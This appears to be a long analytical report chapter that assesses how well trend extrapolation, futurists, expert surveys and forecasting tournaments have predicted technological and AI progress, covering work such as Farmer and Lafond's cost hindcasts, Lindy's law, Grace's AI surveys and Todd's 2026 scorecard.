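In 1956, solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt of output in full sunlight, in 2013 prices. By 2013, they cost 82 cents per watt. The price of coal, after inflation, was about the same as in 1890. Price records like these cover far more time than METR's graph, and researchers have used them to check how far ahead a forecaster can safely extend a trend.

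### Forecasting by continuing the line

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene, beer and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Costs fell by about 2 percent a year for milk, 10 percent for solar modules and 40 percent for transistors.

They then ran hindcasts. For each technology, they went back to every possible year, hid all the later data, estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast the cost in each later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

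The forecasting method was deliberately simple. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. In Farmer and Lafond's model, y changes each year by a fixed amount μ, the trend, plus a random shock n:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t + 1).

The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, which measures how erratic the technology is. Statisticians call this kind of model a *random walk with drift*. If a shortage pushes the price up this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price rather than returning to the old trend line, so shocks accumulate.

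The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it by averaging the last m yearly changes. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times that average to the latest value. The error is then

error = τ(μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks.

The size of a typical error follows from the variance of each part. Each future shock has variance K², so τ independent shocks have variance τK². The estimated trend is an average of m past changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying it by τ makes that τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

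variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

With seven years of past changes, roughly the length of METR's record, a one-year forecast has a variance of K²(1 + 1/7), or 1.14K², and a ten-year forecast has a variance of K²(10 + 100/7), or 24.3K². The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 4.6 times as large at ten years as at one.

More than half of the ten-year variance comes from uncertainty about the trend. A longer record reduces that part, but not the part that comes from future shocks. With 33 years of data, which Farmer and Lafond had for solar modules, the ten-year variance falls to 13K².

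Solar modules had a K of about 0.15. With seven years of data, a forecaster in the middle of that record would have expected the price to fall to 37 percent of its starting level in ten years. Under the model, the price had about a two-in-three chance of ending up between 18 and 77 percent of that level. That range is wide, but an investor could still have concluded that solar power would probably get much cheaper.

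Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years, so shocks add up to more than they would if they were independent. When they allowed for this, the errors matched the model well at nearly every forecast distance up to 20 years. With this correction, and again using seven years of data, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is about six times that of a one-year forecast.

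Wright's law links falling costs to growing production. It says that cost drops by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. In a follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on production were only slightly better than forecasts based on time. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

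### Where the formula is too optimistic

Farmer and Lafond assume that μ never changes. Their historical data include technologies whose trends broke, so the measured errors reflect some breaks. But the formula doesn't account for a trend that shifts more often or more sharply than those in their sample. They note that if μ varies, squared errors can grow even faster than τ².

The sample probably also makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the record couldn't have known which technologies to drop. The hindcasts therefore show how well extrapolation works for technologies that kept improving, but the dispute about AI is partly over whether it will keep improving.

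Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms. METR's long-run doubling time of seven months corresponds to a rate of 1.19, which would make K about 0.92. A ten-year forecast from seven years of data would then have a typical error of 6.5 doublings. With a central forecast of 17 doublings, the range would be about 11 to 24. The last decade had about 15.5 doublings.

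This calculation is only a rough guide. It applies a relationship found in cost data to a measure of ability that has improved faster than any technology in the sample. METR's points also lie so close to a straight line that a K of 0.92 is probably too high. Still, the range includes a decade with a third fewer doublings than the last one, even if the trend doesn't change.

### How long does an unexplained trend last?

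On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates when a trend will break by assuming, as a default, that it will last about as long again as it already has. This rule is known as Lindy's law.

For example, if a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be surprising, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of a very long wait. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems quite likely.

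To turn this into a formula, suppose you come across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed, F, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend is a years old, its full life is a/F. It will last at least t more years if a/F is at least a + t, which means that F is at most a/(a + t). So

chance of lasting at least t more years = a/(a + t).

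Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old in 2026. By the formula he uses, the trend has a 7/9, or 78 percent, chance of lasting two more years, which leaves his 22 percent chance that it ends sooner. Its chance of lasting ten more years is 7/17, or about 41 percent, and it has an even chance of lasting seven more. Alexander says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the formula gives so much probability to extremely long durations.

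The chance that the trend lasts ten more years depends heavily on when it began. If it began in 2012, when deep learning took off, the chance is 14/24, or 58 percent. If it began in April 2024, when the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index changed most, it was about 2.7 years old in December 2026, and the chance is 2.7/12.7, or about 21 percent. The 41 percent figure is also not the probability that the steady-progress claim is true, because the trend could end in a speed-up, which would not make the next decade any less eventful.

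The rule is a fair starting point if you know nothing about what drives the trend and if when you ask has nothing to do with the trend's age. It fails badly when you know more. For example, it would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. The first condition doesn't hold for AI, since we know that compute for the largest training runs almost certainly can't keep growing fivefold a year until 2036. The second is doubtful, because people pay most attention to a trend when it is most dramatic, and that may be near its end. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than using the rule. He uses it mainly to demand an argument from people who are sure that progress is about to stop, which seems reasonable.

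As support, Alexander cites forecasters who repeatedly expected a trend to flatten too soon. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and official energy forecasters kept predicting that new solar installations would too. But these examples are hand-picked, and solar power also provides a counterexample. Farmer and Lafond noted that extending the growth of solar energy would bring it to 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 it generated only about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and most energy use isn't electric. Farmer and Lafond had tested their method on costs but had no comparable test for how quickly people adopt a technology.

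### What happened to people's predictions

Most long-range forecasts come from people's judgement, not from a formula. Their record is hard to check, even though there are many old books about the future. Muehlhauser (2019) found this when he reviewed the evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

Many predictions are too vague to score. In 1964 some forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but they didn't say whether a chess computer would count. Others expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The early internet meets that description only if "wide access" means thousands of people rather than hundreds of millions.

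Precise forecasts can also be hard to grade. To check a prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, researchers had to reconcile sources that didn't give a figure for that year. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the actual figure was about 369. If the only grades are "right" and "wrong", that forecast counts as wrong, even though it was a good one.

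Even a clear score may mean little, partly because forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Getting half of your predictions right is good if you gave each a 50 percent chance, but poor if you were 90 percent sure of each. Researchers also seldom know how well a simple method, such as continuing the trend, would have done on the same questions. Muehlhauser adds that hardly anyone planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. He commissioned a new study of old long-range forecasts and found it difficult to learn from too.

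Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a simpler attempt from 2022. Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three had thought hard about future technology but were famous for their stories, so he was not picking people because their predictions had come true. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and rated each prediction for accuracy and for difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5. Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

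| Writer | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% |

The shares leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. If those counted as wrong, Asimov would drop to 35 percent, Clarke to 40 and Heinlein to 28. Arb also had to guess the target date of most predictions, usually by assuming that a writer's undated predictions covered the same time span as the dated ones.

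Some of the successes are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, a manned expedition would be in planning, and people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. But he also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw people doing business from Bali as easily as from London, but in 1949 he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen.

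In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) wrote for Arb that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky is slightly more positive. He admits that there is no benchmark for a good score, but thinks that being right about half the time on detailed, unobvious questions 30 or more years ahead is respectable for people who were mostly guessing. He expects today's forecasters to do better because they put in much more work. Karnofsky had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a hopeless record of past forecasts would have weakened that argument.

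According to Linch (2022), Dan Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, published a few months later, argued against Karnofsky and Arb that futurists' overall record is quite bad. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which again avoided choosing people for their successes. Ray Kurzweil scored 7 percent for accuracy, Michio Kaku 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others had made too few checkable predictions to score.

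Luu blames bad forecasts on the habit of applying one big idea to everything. Kurzweil's was accelerating progress. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years annually. Kurzweil also extrapolated the growth in computing power in ways that people who worked on chips already knew would fail. Luu found better records among people with detailed knowledge of one field, such as the early leaders of Microsoft. But Luu chose these examples from memory, and people tend to remember the forecasters who were right.

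Kurzweil's scores illustrate Muehlhauser's complaint. An admirer credited him with an 86 percent success rate, but Luu marked the same list of predictions and got 7 percent. A separate project, which Karnofsky cites, assessed Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 and judged about as many true as false. If markers can disagree that much about one man, the difference between Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's "quite bad" may depend more on how they mark than on how well people predict.

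### Forecasts with probabilities

One set of long-range forecasts avoids many of these problems. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected them in 1988 and 1997, and some did not come due until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including secessions.

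A *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Tetlock and colleagues used the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happened, as a benchmark. This was demanding because nobody could have known the base rate in advance.

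| Question | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 10 and 25 years, both groups beat the base rate on both subjects. Experts on nuclear weapons did better still. On average, they had given a 72 percent chance to countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and a 9 percent chance to those that did not. Experts on borders did no better than anyone else.

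The nuclear result rests on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also say they chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". The questions were about existing countries and had two possible outcomes, whereas a forecaster in 2016 who wanted to predict the AI of 2026 would have had to think of the chatbot before giving it a probability. These results show that ten-year forecasts can contain real information, but they are weak evidence about forecasts of inventions.

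### Two years and ten

People often say of technology that we overestimate what will change in two years and underestimate what will change in ten. The saying is usually attributed to Bill Gates and often accompanies the steady-progress claim. It combines two hypotheses, and either could be false.

People would overestimate progress in the short run and underestimate it in the long run if they expected large, equal yearly gains from a technology that was growing exponentially. Suppose a measure starts at 10 and grows by 40 percent a year, while an excited observer expects it to gain 10 points a year. After two years, the observer expects a gain of 20, but the real gain is about 10. After ten years, the observer expects a gain of 100, but the real gain is about 279. If growth slows early enough, though, the observer will be too optimistic about both periods.

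Tetlock and colleagues found something similar in how people handle risk. An event with a 20 percent chance in each five-year period has a 67 percent chance of happening at least once in 25 years. When forecasters gave an event at least a 10 percent chance over five years, most of them raised it too little for longer periods. This could lead people to underestimate distant change. But the direction of the forecasters' errors depended on the subject rather than the time span. They gave nuclear proliferation too high a probability at both 5 and 25 years, and border changes too low a probability at both.

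Other long-range evidence tends to go against the saying. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in their extrapolations up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Their result tests a formula rather than human expectations, but Kurzweil's predictions erred in the same direction. His 1999 forecasts for 2009 were about evenly split between true and false, while the false ones for 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Most of his errors overestimated change.

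The best support for the saying comes from individual cases. Official forecasters underestimated solar power for years. Most executives in Deloitte's 2017 survey expected too much of AI within three years, but few people then expected anything like the agents of 2026. Nobody has counted how often such cases occur compared with opposite cases, such as fusion power and hovering cars, which people expected within decades but still don't have.

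Scoring old predictions can't easily settle whether people underestimate long-run change, because it catches overestimates much better than underestimates. A futurist's failed prediction of a moon base counts as an error, but failing to foresee social media doesn't, because there is no prediction to score. The record will therefore contain plenty of overestimates even if people mostly underestimate long-run change. A fair test would require asking people now how much they expect life to change by 2028 and by 2036, on some agreed measure, and asking again on both dates how much it has changed.

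Even a positive result would not establish the steady-progress claim, because the saying compares a decade with what people expected of it, while the claim compares it with the decade before. The years to 2036 could surprise almost everyone and still bring less change than the years since 2016.

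## What expert surveys and forecasting tournaments predicted

In May 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and four colleagues began emailing machine-learning researchers to ask when AI would be able to fold laundry, write school essays or prove new theorems. Ten years have passed, so their survey is the closest thing to a direct test of how well experts can forecast a decade of AI progress.

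### The 2016 survey, ten years on

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of people who had published at the field's two main conferences the year before the survey. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. For each of 32 milestones, a random group of respondents, sometimes as few as 24, estimated when it would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

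Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The survey's "median" date for a milestone is when the average curve reaches 50 percent. On this measure, respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be feasible by the middle of 2026, and gave a 50 percent chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

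Levermore (2023) graded the 32 milestones for AI Impacts in February 2023, and Alexander graded them that June in *Through a Glass Darkly*, with help from judges. They agreed on 31. The table compares the published medians with Alexander's dates and adds two mathematics milestones that AI met later. "On time" means within about a year.

| Milestone | Even odds by | Met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
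| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | On time |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2022 | On time |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2022 | On time |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2022 | 2 years early |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years early |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 (disputed) | 3 years early |
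| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Recreate a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | 2021 | 7 years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2026 | At least 24 years early |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2026 (disputed) | 33 years early |
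| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 4 years late |
| Beat the best players at *StarCraft II* | 2022 | Not by mid-2023 (disputed) | Late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by mid-2023 | Late |

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems for which a foundation had offered a million dollars each. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Systems that can do this can surely match the best undergraduates. The table also omits several less dramatic milestones because their forecast dates came after the two gradings, such as translating like an untrained bilingual person (2024), assembling any LEGO set (2024) and reading aloud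 like a voice actor (2025).

AI progressed faster than forecast in text, code and mathematics and slower in games and robotics, a pattern Levermore had already noticed in 2023. The respondents seem to have ranked tasks partly by how hard they are for people, and far more people can play *Angry Birds* than can win the Putnam. Researchers still thought this way in 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked them to name a job that would be among the last machines could take over (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The most common category of answer was "computer and mathematical" work, roughly the respondents' own field.

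Some of the grades depend on how strictly one reads the question. The two graders disagreed only on the high-school essay, which Levermore did not count as met a few months after ChatGPT's release. The theorem-proving milestone required AI to think up the theorems as well as prove them, whereas most of the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had already posed. It is even harder to judge when a milestone became "feasible." DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached the top 0.2 percent of *StarCraft II* players by 2019, when the company moved on to other work. If another year of work would have produced a champion, the milestone was feasible three years before the forecast date rather than after it. The same may be true of *Angry Birds*, which well-funded laboratories have little reason to work on.

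In 2023, Alexander judged that the experts had got it "just right", with six milestones too early and six too late. Their published date for the high-school essay was 2026, three years later than it actually arrived. Grace and colleagues got that date by averaging two groups of respondents, one asked to name a year and the other asked to give a probability for a fixed number of years ahead. Alexander marvelled that the experts had named 2023, but that was the median for the first group alone.

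Levermore gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Had they put every milestone 1.5 times further away, they would have scored 0.27, and 1.5 times nearer would have given 0.29. That suggests no strong bias in either direction up to early 2023. It is not a very impressive score, though. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, so someone who somehow knew that total in advance, and said 31 percent for every milestone, would also have scored about 0.21. (Levermore rounded the experts' probabilities down, which probably made them look a little worse than they were.)

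The 2023 gradings also came too soon to show the worst mistakes. Forecasts of 2050 and 2059 for the two mathematics milestones counted in the experts' favour because no AI had yet matched the best Putnam students, but three years later these forecasts were the largest errors on the list.

### The same questions, asked again

Experts have been polled about human-level AI since 1972, when Donald Michie asked the audience of a lecture series in London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought it would take at least 50 years. They were right, although a minimum is easier to get right than a specific date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who gave even odds of success by some point between 2040 and 2050. That survey set a lower bar, asking only for a machine that could do most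 jobs about as well as a typical person.

The four later surveys in the table used stricter, broadly similar definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports the 2019 survey, and Grace led the other three.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Even odds of AI that can do everything people do |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | Not directly comparable | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
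| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The predicted date did not change while AI went from voice assistants to GPT-3. The 2022 respondents did much worse than their predecessors at predicting concrete milestones. Nine of the milestones they considered had been reached by mid-2023, all earlier than they expected. They had put five of these four to ten years away, but ChatGPT met all five about three months after the survey closed. They even expected AI to start winning at poker in 2027, though it had already done so in 2019.

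Alexander suspects that many respondents were choosing a sensible-sounding number of years rather than a date. "About six years" suggests that a problem is hard but that good people are working on it, and the answer would have sounded as reasonable in 2022 as in 2016. If the milestone is reached in 2022, only the 2016 group's forecast will look accurate, although both groups reasoned the same way. The data fit this explanation fairly well. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date slipped by three years, halfway between keeping the original date and keeping the original number of years away.

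In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT came out, the predicted date for AI that can do everything moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The average date for the 32 tasks that Grace had included in both surveys moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of those tasks moved later. Researchers had apparently changed their views on AI's long-term direction more than their views on what it would do next.

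The 2023 survey included a new question about when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents put it 27 years away, in about 2050. Grace's team surveyed more than a thousand researchers in December 2024, after OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, and Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. 21 months after that survey, OpenAI published its AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

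An even chance by 2054 allows for some chance by 2026, so one early success doesn't show that the full range of answers was unreasonable. But the success came 28 years early on a 30-year forecast, and the many lesser results in the following weeks make it hard to attribute the miss to luck.

### "By what year?" and "How likely by then?"

These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AI that could do everything. Their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. The two questions are logically equivalent, and Grace and colleagues don't know which produces better forecasts, so they gave both equal weight to reach the headline date of 2047.

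The same thing happened in 2016. Respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 song gave a median of 10 years, but respondents asked how likely this was within 10 years gave a median of 27.5 percent. This is probably because most people haven't settled on a probability for each year, so they pick a round number when asked for a year and cautious percentages when asked for three of them.

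The gap between forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations" is even larger. In 2016 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2061, but not to be able to do every job until 2138. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116. Since jobs consist of tasks, the second date should be close to the first. Grace and colleagues can't explain the difference. Respondents had to think about truck drivers and surgeons before answering the question about jobs, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Or they may have been predicting when employers would actually replace people, despite being told to ignore that.

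Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected AI that could do everything in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

The most extreme example comes from outside these surveys. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) reports that the institute once asked the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. People who answered in the form "1 in X", and were shown examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a figure about 750,000 times lower.

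Researchers can get different headline dates from identical answers because they have to choose what type of curve to fit to each person's three points and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Question wording alone shifts the dates by more than the ten-year period that this report covers.

### Hanson's straight line

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already tried to avoid this problem in 2012. He thought researchers know much more about the past of their own specialty than about the future of AI as a whole, so he asked them about the past and made the forecast himself.

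Hanson asked people who had worked in one branch of AI for about 20 years how far that branch had come in that time, as a percentage of the distance to human-level ability, and whether progress had sped up. Typical answers were 5 to 10 percent, and hardly anyone had noticed an acceleration. He then extrapolated at a constant rate, so a field that covered 10 percent of the distance in 20 years would need another 180 years to reach human level, and one that covered 5 percent would need another 380. Even a field that had covered a sixth of the distance would need another century.

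Like the steady-progress claim, this linear extrapolation assumes that the next stretch of years will bring as much progress as the last. It leads to the opposite conclusion because Hanson's respondents were looking back on a period that seemed to have brought little progress, while someone in 2026 is looking back on one that brought a lot.

Machines still can't do everything people can, so Hanson's forecast has not, strictly speaking, been refuted. But it implied that each field would cover only another 5 or 10 percent of the distance in the 20 years after 2012. Speech recognition reached the level of a typical person in ten years, by the gradings above, and translation and image recognition also advanced far faster than the forecast implied.

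The line misled partly because "percentage of the way to human level" has no agreed scale. A researcher has to guess how much work remains, and the guess depends on the methods available at the time. The line may also have misled because progress curved upward. Suppose a field went from 1 percent of human level to 6 percent in 20 years by growing at a constant percentage rate. A straight line would put human level 376 years away, but at the same growth rate the field would reach it in about 31.

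Curvature can't be the whole explanation, however, because researchers in such a field should have noticed more than twice as much progress in the second decade as in the first, and most of those Hanson asked had noticed no such acceleration. They could not have known that the period they were describing was about to end. In 2012 a deep-learning system won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years the same approach had become dominant in speech, translation and games. Hanson's method treats progress in each branch of AI as separate, but after 2012 most branches advanced through the same approach.

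Grace and colleagues asked questions like Hanson's in 2016. Of their respondents, 67 percent said their field had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and 10 percent said the opposite. These answers conflicted with the assumption of a constant rate, made about four years earlier.

### Tournaments and panels

Most survey respondents answer once, in a few minutes, and nobody scores their predictions. Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy and often include *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting politics and world events.

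The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI and other risks. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them, but the two groups' forecasts about AI converged little. Asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, the superforecasters gave a median of 2035 and the AI specialists 2030. Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

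In 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. According to its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more and another quarter at 30 percent or less. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the median for 2030 was 20 percent.

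LEAP's experts also expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 percent. The median expert thought that by 2040 AI would rank as a "technology of the century". That would be a very large effect, but a modest one compared with what AI companies have predicted. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts his remark with LEAP's results.

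Around the end of 2024, the non-profit AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the next twelve months. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent on FrontierMath, which already beat the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. Respondents also expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real faults in software, to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the best models fell short.

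### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd published the broadest recent comparison of forecasts with results. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and he compared the panel's forecasts and his own with 18 months of progress.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
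| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were more optimistic than most of the panel's but still far too low. The third forecast became outdated even sooner. The panel's organisers opened that round of questions on 20 April 2026, and METR published a horizon for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the round closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

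Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, since things they promised within six months typically took between six and 18. Revenue forecasts followed the same pattern, and by July revenue had passed superforecasters' estimate for the end of 2026. Events moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, which many people had dismissed as wild. However, forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or total output.

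The ranking is plausible, but it rests on a small number of questions, many of them about mathematics and programming, where AI improved fastest. Todd also explains why so many people erred in the same direction. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began with reasoning models would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 percent as a small gain, when it often takes as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Todd found that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

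### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. The number of practising radiologists in the United States has since grown, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions. That same year, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. At the end of 2024, self-driving cars made 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips. LEAP's experts expect that share to reach 20 percent by the end of 2030.

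Long-range forecasts have also predicted advances too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed episodes like this for Open Philanthropy because people often cite them as a reason to discount today's forecasts.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 29 failures but leaves out successes by design, so it can't show how often predictions fail. The State of AI Report, an annual review, provides a stricter record. Its editors have published and graded 69 predictions for the year ahead since 2018, and they count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is a reasonable result for bold one-year predictions.

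A grader's rules also affect whether forecasts seem too optimistic or too pessimistic. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within months, which AI Forecast Ledger marks as "missed". Todd's scorecard counts a prediction that comes true a year late as slightly optimistic. Both descriptions are fair, but company leaders would seem usually wrong to someone who saw only the Ledger's and nearly always right to someone who saw only Todd's.

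The radiology and driving forecasts were wrong mostly about impact. By 2016 software could already do parts of both jobs in demonstrations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that research and deployment happen on very different time scales, and that people make outrageously wrong predictions when they jump from one to the other. A radiologist also talks to doctors and patients and takes responsibility for a diagnosis, and a driverless car has to handle rare situations that demonstrations leave out. Benchmarks measure none of this, which helps explain why forecasts from the same decade were 30 years too late for mathematics and many years too early for driverless cars.

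### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Expert forecasts have shifted widely in the past two years, toward both later and earlier dates. When the AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions, its researchers had moved their dates slightly later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November 2026, they and their co-authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

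The superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, but this later reversed. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. Researchers are also less comfortable with the pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

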